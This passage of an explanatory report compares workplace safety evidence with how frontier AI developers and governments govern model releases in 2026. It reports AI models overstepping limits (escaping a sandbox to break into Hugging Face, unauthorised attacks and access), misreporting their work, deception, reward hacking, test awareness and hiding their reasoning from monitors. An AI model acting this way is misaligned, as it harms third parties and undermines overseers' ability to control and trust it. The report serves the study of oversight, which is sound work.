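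The evidence is thinnest for disasters. Only four of the studies that Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed looked at fatal accidents. More than a third of the 120 evaluations concerned cuts and jabs from sharp objects or strains from overexertion, and none covered offshore work. Strong results for needles may not apply to refineries, because a needle with a built-in guard protects a nurse on the day it arrives, while an automatic cut-off on a tower protects people only if engineers keep testing it for years and nobody switches it off. At Texas City, automatic alarms had failed because of poor maintenance. Engineering controls in process plants therefore depend more on budgets, staffing and competence than the injury studies suggest.

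### The case for training

Defenders of training can fairly object that the reviews' poor results come from a weak version of it. The pooled result for teaching rests on three studies, of student nurses in China, health workers in Iran and motorcycle riders in Nigeria. The Chinese nurses had an hour's lecture and a 20-minute video. In another study, American loggers watched one 14-minute film, and researchers looked for a fall in deaths and injuries over eight years. Employers can learn very little from such results about courses in which people practise a skill and receive feedback. The interval for teaching, 0.56 to 1.46, is also wide enough to include a reduction of more than 40%.

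Better courses have better results. *In Search of Concrete Outcomes* covers 35 educational programmes whose researchers measured injuries. Seventeen found a significant reduction, including four of the eight randomised trials. If training had no effect, about one trial in forty would find a significant reduction by chance. Most of the successful programmes used discussion, practice or feedback, or combined teaching with other measures. But all eight trials had a moderate or high risk of bias, and researchers may leave disappointing trials unpublished. Both trials in manufacturing found fewer injuries, whereas only one study in construction found a significant effect, and it had no comparison group.

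Employers also have no engineering solution for some hazards. Televerket could not rebuild Sweden's roads, so it made sense to teach its drivers to handle them. Hospitals face the same limit when a patient deteriorates in an unexpected way. Engineering controls work best against dangers that have already been identified, but a trained person may notice a new one.

The strongest argument for training is that it helped many of the other measures work. Hospitals taught nurses to use the safer needles before removing the old ones. Armstrong and colleagues note that a surgical checklist often needs training or enforcement to be effective. Dyreborg and colleagues describe training as ineffective "in the absence of other efforts", but they warn against reading their results as a reason to stop it.

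This is a good argument for including training in a safety programme, but a weaker one for spending extra money on it. Education was already the most common kind of measure in the surgical studies, at 38%, against 11% for equipment and 2% for redesigning the operating room. It is cheaper and easier to introduce, so many workplaces have probably made the gains it offers and fewer have tried the alternatives. Among American carpenters, nail gun injuries per hour of use fell by 43% over four years as more carpenters received training and more used guns with a safer trigger. Both helped, but in every year the trigger prevented more injuries across the workforce than the training did.

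## How frontier AI developers decide to release a model

AI companies already use all three kinds of measure. They hire safety staff, answer to boards, investors and a few new laws, and test each model before customers can use it. But neither the US nor the EU formally requires a licence to release a model, so its developer usually decides whether it is safe enough.

### From training to release

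A developer first trains a model to predict text, then improves it through *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and the training process rewards the better attempts. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes how the company behind ChatGPT controls the risks. A model passes through three stages, with a safety review before each move. The table draws on the summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

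| Stage | Who uses the model | What it can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers | Isolated computers with no internet connection | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for ordinary work | The internet, staff messages and the company's source code | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers | Customers' own systems | Alignment, filters and investigation of misuse |

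*Alignment* means how reliably a model does what its developers intend. OpenAI runs alignment tests before employees can use a model for ordinary work. Some tests check for particular failures, such as bypassing security limits, and others replay records of past coding sessions to see how the new model behaves. Employees then find problems that the tests missed. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model for long tasks whose internal use OpenAI had to pause because of such problems.

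A *capability test* measures what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a company policy from April 2025, sets two thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must reduce the risk sufficiently before releasing it. At the Critical threshold, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Executives who are also responsible for revenue therefore normally make the final decision.

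Other developers have similar policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists what these policies share, including conditions for halting development and a timetable for tests. The companies write the policies themselves and can change them. OpenAI announced a revision in August 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

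Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a *system card*. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and the ability to speed up AI research. For its most capable models, the company also brings in outside testers. It can then widen access gradually, as it did with GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI reserves some hacking and biology abilities for users it has vetted.

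### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

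OpenAI then paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons: the break-in and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. The company also made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which increases the computing they use by about 20%.

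On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger safeguards.

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but called off the release on 28 September. The model was less lazy than its predecessor, but it was more deceptive and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of its work, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*, reports that it also went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns, according to Beaumont (2026),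 *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

With this decision, OpenAI gave up a launch just before its yearly developer conference, which is evidence that a company will sometimes hold back a more capable model. But GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only 25 days, so OpenAI still had a strong product to sell. The company also planned to build later versions from the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks afterwards.

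According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault. Outsiders would need to compare the scores of GPT-6.1 and the new model with the pass mark to tell whether the company had fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

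The tests may also be getting less reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did, and in some tests it was better at hiding its reasoning from monitors. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can pass and still cause harm in use. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry, expects OpenAI's monitoring of its models' written reasoning to lose most of its value. He accepts that, for now, monitors that also watch a model's actions could catch some attempts at sabotage.

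### What pushes a company to release or to wait

Competition is probably the strongest pressure to release. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that some users promised to switch to Anthropic after the delay. He expects companies further behind, such as Google and Meta, to have a stronger incentive to ignore safety concerns.

OpenAI makes a similar argument for common rules. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI said pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose a month's delay costs a company $300 million if its rivals release on time, but only $50 million if they also wait. If the delay would prevent $200 million in expected losses from a safety problem, the company gains by waiting only if its rivals wait too. OpenAI has proposed that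 developers show their safeguards work before they cross agreed limits, but it did not specify where the first limit should be or how to pass the check.

A company that can't serve more customers loses less revenue by delaying a model. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra was using so much computing power, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

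Some people suspected that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 to impress investors with the power of its technology. Jackson thought this unlikely to be the whole story, because investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. Many employees of AI companies also hold shares or options, so the people who run the safety tests can lose money if a delay lowers the company's value.

Fear for its reputation can make a company more careful, but only if outsiders learn what went wrong. In June, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) gained access to a portal of Australia's public health insurer. Jackson writes that OpenAI apparently did not tell Australian officials for weeks. Under the disclosure policy OpenAI described in November, any employee can propose making an incident public, and if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

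### Safety staff who speak up or leave

Person-focused measures at AI companies include hiring people who care about safety and encouraging them to object. Dissent can work, since the company's own researchers influenced the GPT-6.1 decision, but several staff concluded in 2026 that it was not working well enough.

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, personally estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade but judged current models low-risk.

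David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October. He called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff to quit. The case for leaving is that good safety researchers make a company look trustworthy and help it build stronger models. If many left, the company would find it harder to test its models and reassure customers and governments. The case for staying is that the company would probably replace them with people less inclined to object, and outsiders would lose informed sources inside. If the researchers who worried about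 GPT-6.1 had resigned in August, OpenAI might have released it.

Which case is stronger depends largely on whether managers listen to dissent when acting on it would be expensive. The GPT-6.1 delay is only one example, and it was short. Resignations may also have had some effect. In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that he was considering a joint pause with rival companies. This followed resignations and public warnings from former researchers, but also the Hugging Face break-in, so it is unclear how much the resignations contributed.

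### Who controls the company

Boards and share structures determine who can overrule the executives. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) describes the arrangement at Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company, so they don't directly profit from a quick release. On almost everything else, the seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes through a single share. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing those votes.

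Public shareholders would therefore have very little power over whether Anthropic releases a model. The trust's independence matters only if the trustees choose directors who will challenge the founders. The company can also amend the trust's powers.

The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation includes a safety committee that oversees OpenAI's release decisions. This gives the company a check with a mission other than profit, although executives make the decisions.

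### Evaluators inside the companies

A developer can also let outsiders see how it makes decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. The six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require METR to remove some sensitive details.

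METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. One review (METR, 2026) examined the company's argument about the danger of models automating AI research. METR published both the original review and an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Outside review can therefore change what a company publishes, but changing whether it releases a model is harder.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. The nonprofit also works from a building that hosts some of those companies' employees. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to supervisors working inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at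 any time.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything the public would need to judge its safety, because some of that information would help criminals or competitors. Outsiders with deep access can check the information and report their conclusions. Anthropic also wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. A critic could accept all this and still want someone to have the power to stop a release.

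Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Accenture helps companies and governments adopt AI, so unlike METR, it has an interest in the industry's growth.

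OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for resolving disputes, talking to employees, declaring conflicts of interest and publishing findings. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Government testers are more independent of the companies. According to Jackson, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The institute published this finding on 28 September, nearly four weeks after the model went on sale. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it described as real.

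### Laws in the EU, California and New York

Three laws set penalties for the largest developers.

| Law | Main duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Publish a safety framework and test summaries, report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
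| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

A company with annual sales of $30 billion could be fined up to $900 million under the EU law, but up to about $1 million for a single violation of California's. The European Commission can also require a company to restrict or withdraw a model, which would usually cost it far more than a state fine.

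Under California's whistleblower protections, a large developer may not punish employees responsible for assessing safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities, and it must give those employees an anonymous way to report one inside the company. This supports person-focused measures by making it less risky to speak up. The protections don't cover every employee, though, and a worker whose shares would lose value still has a reason to stay silent.

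Both state laws leave the company to write its own safety framework. California can fine a developer that breaks its published promises, but a developer that first weakens those promises and explains the change may face no penalty. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, matches the company's practices to California's law and the EU's code of practice. In it, OpenAI says that its own policy sometimes goes further than the law.

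OpenAI has also called for safety cases before training continues. A *safety case* is a written, structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats them as a goal and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new generation of models behaves in unexpected ways.

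### The US government's role in releases

In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order did not require a licence, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government has created a licensing system in practice.

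On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company restored them on 1 July. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI initially limited the release. Seeing a rival lose its best products for nearly three weeks gives a company a strong reason to cooperate with a voluntary scheme.

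Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised the government that they would work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 the day before AI executives were due to meet Trump in Washington. The company cited its test results, though the timing may have made the decision easier.

Jackson argues that governments, not companies, should decide whether a model is safe enough to release, because the companies have strong financial reasons to be reckless. OpenAI partly agrees. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, it asks governments to build up public institutions that can evaluate models before release, and to change the incentives that push developers to move too fast.

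The 2026 arrangement gives officials influence over releases, but the public has little way to judge how they use it. In November, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported that the administration would not disclose details of the framework. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what a model must do to pass, or whether the government treats rival companies alike.

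## Which results apply to AI release decisions

AI companies and governments already use versions of most of the measures in the case studies. A measure that worked in a mine or a hospital could still fail at an AI company, because the conditions that made it work may be missing. Five questions help to test whether a result carries over:

1. Does the same mechanism exist? Mine inspections prevent accidents partly because inspectors can order repairs, so an inspector without that power might achieve much less.
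2. Can anyone count the harm? Without a count, nobody can tell whether the measure worked.
3. Can the people under scrutiny improve the figures without reducing the harm? Chinese officials could, by reclassifying deaths.
4. Who bears the harm? Owners who pay for an accident have a reason to prevent it, which is weaker when the victims are strangers who may never claim.
5. Does the decision come up often enough for people to learn from the results? Surgeons operate every week, but a developer releases a major model only a few times a year.

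### How many accidents a comparison needs

Suppose half of an industry adopts a measure that cuts its accident rate by 50%, and the other half does the same amount of work without it. Let *N* be the expected number of accidents in the untreated half. The expected number in the treated half is then *N*/2, so the expected difference is also *N*/2. If accidents happen independently, the standard error of this difference is √(*N* + *N*/2), or √(1.5*N*).

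Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a test at the 5% significance level. For that, the gap must be 2.8 standard errors wide (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance):

*N/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5N), so N = 2.8² × 1.5 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 47*

The untreated half therefore needs about 47 expected accidents. American mines had 28 deaths in the 2025 fiscal year, and at that rate half of the mines would reach 47 in a little over three years. Detecting a smaller effect, such as the 9.4% reduction that followed random inspections in California, would require about 1,700 expected injuries in the untreated group.

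Suppose that six companies build frontier models and that each has a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. Three companies without the intervention would together take almost 1,600 years, on average, to cause 47 disasters.

Smaller incidents happen often enough for researchers to count them. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that, since late August 2026, a new case of AI agents acting outside their instructions had come to light every week or two. At that rate, half the industry would reach 47 incidents in roughly two to four years. Researchers would need more than 47 if incidents shared a cause, as they often do. Fewer small incidents also do not necessarily mean a lower risk of disaster, as BP's injury rates showed.

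The models would also change during those years. METR estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Mines changed slowly enough that a training rule from 2000 meant much the same thing in 2006, but a safety measure that worked on the models of 2025 might do little for the models of 2027.

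The victims are different too. Most of the harm in the case studies fell on patients and workers, who had a relationship with the organisation that hurt them, whereas an AI model can hurt people who never used it. When an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, it harmed a company that had no say in the test. The closest parallels are people living near a nuclear plant and landowners near abandoned oil wells.

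The table applies the five questions to the main results.

| Result from the case studies | Closest AI counterpart | Does it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| More inspections reduced mine accidents | Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Under conditions: someone can act on the findings, and the company can't narrow the access |
| Higher fines had no detectable effect before inspections increased | Fines in AI laws | Yes for state fines. EU fines could do better if officials detect violations |
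| Putting safety records in financial reports reduced injuries | AI companies selling shares to the public | Under conditions: outsiders compile the records |
| Rewards for low counts led officials to alter the counts | Rewards tied to test scores or incident tallies | Yes |
| Compulsory bonds drove out small oil producers | Compulsory insurance for AI developers | No for the largest developers. Under conditions for smaller firms |
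| Training with compulsory briefings reduced surgical deaths | Release reviews | Under conditions: reviewers can delay a release, and outsiders check that reviews happen |

### Inspectors and embedded evaluators

The outside evaluators now working inside AI companies are the industry's closest equivalent to mine inspectors. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give such evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so they could check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.

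METR's work at Anthropic that autumn shows what this can achieve. Its staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks there and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours, five times what MSHA spent at an average coal mine in 2025. But METR spent those hours mainly on one subject, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, while a mine inspector checks for a long list of familiar hazards.

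METR could publish its conclusions, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, although METR could say that material had been removed. Сизов reports that the tighter terms Anthropic announced in October limit redactions to narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and allow METR to say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

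METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees with the company on one point, finding it plausible that they had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Unlike a mine inspector, METR could not set a deadline for a fix, and it published its finding nearly four months after 15 July.

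OpenAI's scheme raises a different problem, because a company that grants access can also limit it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised OpenAI's choice of evaluators and noted that it had admitted them voluntarily, but judged that the scheme did not meet Altman's pledge.

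One of the four groups, Apollo Research, soon complained. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The work was to cover training, testing and use inside the company. In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had interpreted that scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. The public heard about the dispute within weeks, probably because Apollo had negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work.

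The inspection results therefore apply only if someone can order a fix or delay a release based on what evaluators find, and if the company can't narrow the inspection once it starts. A government could meet both conditions by law. Until then, evaluators can influence a company mainly through publicity. Publicity may help, but it isn't what produced the 9.4% reduction in California, where inspectors worked for a state agency that could enforce the law.

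### Fines

The finding that mines did not respond to higher fines applies directly to the American state laws. If a month's delay would cost a company $300 million, as in the earlier example, a fine of $1 million in California or $3 million in New York would not change its decision, even if it were certain to be caught.

The EU's maximum fine is large enough to affect release decisions. If it came to $900 million, a company that broke the law to avoid a delay costing $300 million would come out ahead on average only if the chance of the full fine were below one in three. That chance depends on whether officials can find out what happened inside the company. Evaluators, whistleblower protections and compulsory incident reports could help them do so, as inspectors do in mining.

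An order to withdraw a model is a stronger threat than any of these fines because it stops the model's sales at once, even if the company could afford a fine. Anthropic lost sales this way in June, when the US government forced it to withdraw its two best models. MSHA's withdrawal orders are the mining equivalent, but no study has isolated their effect on accidents, so the case for copying them rests on the incentive they create.

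The state penalties may not last. A leaked federal bill drafted by Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was not sure it was better than passing nothing. He found the bill stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others.

### Safety records for investors

Injuries fell at listed companies' mines after the companies began including safety records in their financial reports. Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public, so investors could soon put similar pressure on an AI company. Its founders' control of the votes would not prevent this, because the mutual funds in the mining study reacted by selling shares rather than by outvoting managers. A falling share price would hurt Anthropic's employees as well as its founders.

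But the mining companies were disclosing citations from government inspectors, who applied the same rules to every mine. No one produces a comparable record for AI developers. If each company described its own incidents in its own words, investors could not tell whether a company that reported few incidents was careful or was leaving some out.

Investors might also welcome news that raises safety concerns, whereas a citation for a badly supported mine roof would not appeal to them. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast, which gives the company less time to understand each model before the next one arrives. Shareholders may nevertheless see that finding as a reason to buy.

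The mining result would apply if regulators defined which incidents every developer must report and had outsiders audit the reports. This would probably be cheap, since mines owned by listed companies lost little output. Companies that stay private would escape the rule unless lawmakers extended it to them.

### Test scores and incident tallies

A board could tie executives' pay to a model's test scores or to the number of incidents. Release policies already reward good scores, since a developer can sell a model that passes. The warnings from China and BP apply to both measures, because the developer usually produces the figures itself.

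One of Anthropic's figures was just below a round number, as were the death totals of many Chinese provinces. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in its private report, where its central estimate was just under two. It thought that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

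A single figure cannot show whether anyone manipulated it, and the private report gives an innocent explanation for the public wording. Fisman and Wang could detect manipulation in China because they had data from many provinces over many years. A handful of developers each publishing a few such figures a year will not produce enough data for that test, so outsiders would have to inspect the underlying evidence, as METR did.

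Another weakness of incident tallies is that they depend on what one counts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. A mistake in an outside supplier's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had also taken unauthorised actions online in one of the institute's tests. A tally could count these as four incidents or as two causes, or leave them all out as unrepresentative because the models were deliberately run without their usual safeguards against hacking.

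Anthropic published its three incidents itself. A bonus for having few incidents would have given its managers a reason to withhold them, and would have favoured any rival that looked for incidents less carefully. Medicare's penalty for complications has the same flaw. Like the trading-stamp schemes, a reward for fewer AI incidents would need checks by outsiders, including the companies whose systems the models broke into.

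### Compulsory insurance

The Texas bond rule worked mostly through its effect on small firms and barely affected the largest producers. Frontier developers resemble those large producers and could afford almost any premium, so a similar rule would not drive out the worst of them.

A large developer can also pay for most accidents. A company worth $500 billion could cover $10 billion of damage caused by its model, so liability gives it a reason to be careful, provided that a court can trace the damage to the model. Extreme losses could still make it judgment-proof, like the small oil firms. If it had a 0.1% chance per year of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $5 billion a year, but its own expected loss would be only $500 million a year because it can't lose more than it is worth.

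Private insurers could not pay $5 trillion either. If lawmakers capped AI developers' liability at what insurers could cover, as Congress did for nuclear plants, insurance would improve incentives only for accidents that cause less damage than the cap.

Insurers could be more useful if they charged less to developers with verified safeguards. In Dubin and Rothwell's model of reactor owners, such a discount worked much better than a higher uniform payment. But insurers have little loss history on which to base premiums, and would depend on evaluators to judge which safeguards work.

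Two other proposals aim to make liability effective before a disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) draws on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare to argue that frontier developers should document their safety work thoroughly, so that others can verify their claims and assign responsibility after an accident. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when an AI system causes limited harm in a way that risked a far larger one, courts should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would then pay while it still had the money. But courts would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts disagree widely about such estimates.

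The Texas result is more relevant to smaller firms that build products on other companies' models. Some of them could cause damage that exceeds the firm's value, and insurers could refuse to cover the careless ones. As with the oil bonds, insurers might also turn away careful firms whose records are too short to assess.

### Training and release reviews

Release reviews are the natural place for an AI company to copy the veterans' hospitals, which combined a course with compulsory briefings. A review, like a briefing, gives people a last chance to find a problem and say so.

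The review's benefit depends on people knowing how to do it and being unable to skip it. BP skipped its safety review at Texas City because the coordinator didn't know the rule covered his unit. An AI company could make the same mistake with a model that staff treat as a minor update. Someone outside the product team needs to check that each review happened.

The review also has to test the right things, because it can stop only the faults that someone detects, as OpenAI detected faults in GPT-6.1 Astra. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to find out how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The project is one of the few outside checks on the tests themselves.

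Learning from experience is the method that applies least well to AI release decisions. The veterans' hospitals each carried out hundreds of operations a year, whereas OpenAI made three release decisions on its Astra models between September and November 2026. Staff can't learn from results that arrive so rarely, but they can practise. They could review old models whose faults are now known, without being told which ones caused trouble, and rehearse withdrawing a model from customers. The mine and hospital evidence suggests that practice with feedback works better than lectures, though the evidence is stronger for improved skills than for reduced harm.

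### Do people matter more when the hazards are new?

Some people would object that mines and hospitals are a poor guide to AI releases because their hazards are familiar. A regulator can require a guard on a conveyor because conveyors have been crushing hands for a century. In 2020, nobody could have written a rule about a model that escapes its test environment and breaks into another company. On this view, AI companies should spend more on hiring and training perceptive, conscientious people, because only people can notice a danger that no rule describes.

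Who makes the decisions matters a great deal in frontier AI, because only a few dozen executives and safety staff make them. In an industry with 10,000 quarries and gravel pits, one careless owner hardly affects the national accident rate. At BP, one refinery head refused to make the full 25% cut that London had demanded, which also suggests that individuals can make a difference.

However, people who notice a danger can't always act on it. Foremen at Upper Big Branch knew the ventilation needed repair, but managers threatened to fire them for stopping work to fix it. Incentives also influence what people look for. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Behrend argued that policymakers need to understand the incentives behind people's behaviour and identify those that would lead to unintended results.

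Some structural measures also protect against hazards that nobody foresaw. Moving the trailers at Texas City would have saved the 15 people who died, whatever had caused the explosion. Cutting a model off from the internet likewise limits what it can damage, even if no one predicted what it would try. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Сизов, Anthropic began cutting its internal tests off from the live internet in October because it could not reliably control its agents. This engineering control still depends on people, as the supplier's faulty test environment showed in July.

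Mowshowitz thinks a company like Anthropic could build safe AI if doing so mainly requires operational excellence and people who care. If the technical problem goes beyond what the company's methods can solve, he thinks a good culture won't be enough. The case studies don't show which is true, because engineers and doctors already knew how to control every hazard in them.

The results suggest a stronger case for relying on good people to notice problems than to decide what to do next, because money and careers influence those decisions most. A company that relies on its staff's judgement should therefore also give someone who doesn't profit from a launch the power to delay it.

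### When the worker is a model

AI companies increasingly give work to teams of AI agents, so they also have to choose between training the worker and changing the working conditions. *Alignment training*, which teaches a model how to behave, is the person-focused option, and giving one agent in a team authority over safety is a structure-focused option. Researchers can repeat an experiment on a team of agents dozens of times in identical conditions, which no hospital can do with its staff.

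*AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents were better than a single agent at meeting business goals across 12 tasks, but less aligned. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) then investigated why, and what would help.

In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so catching the required 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how far to favour safety. The researchers ran the experiment about 30 times with a single agent and about 30 times with a project manager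 and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other recent models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the team does on another task.

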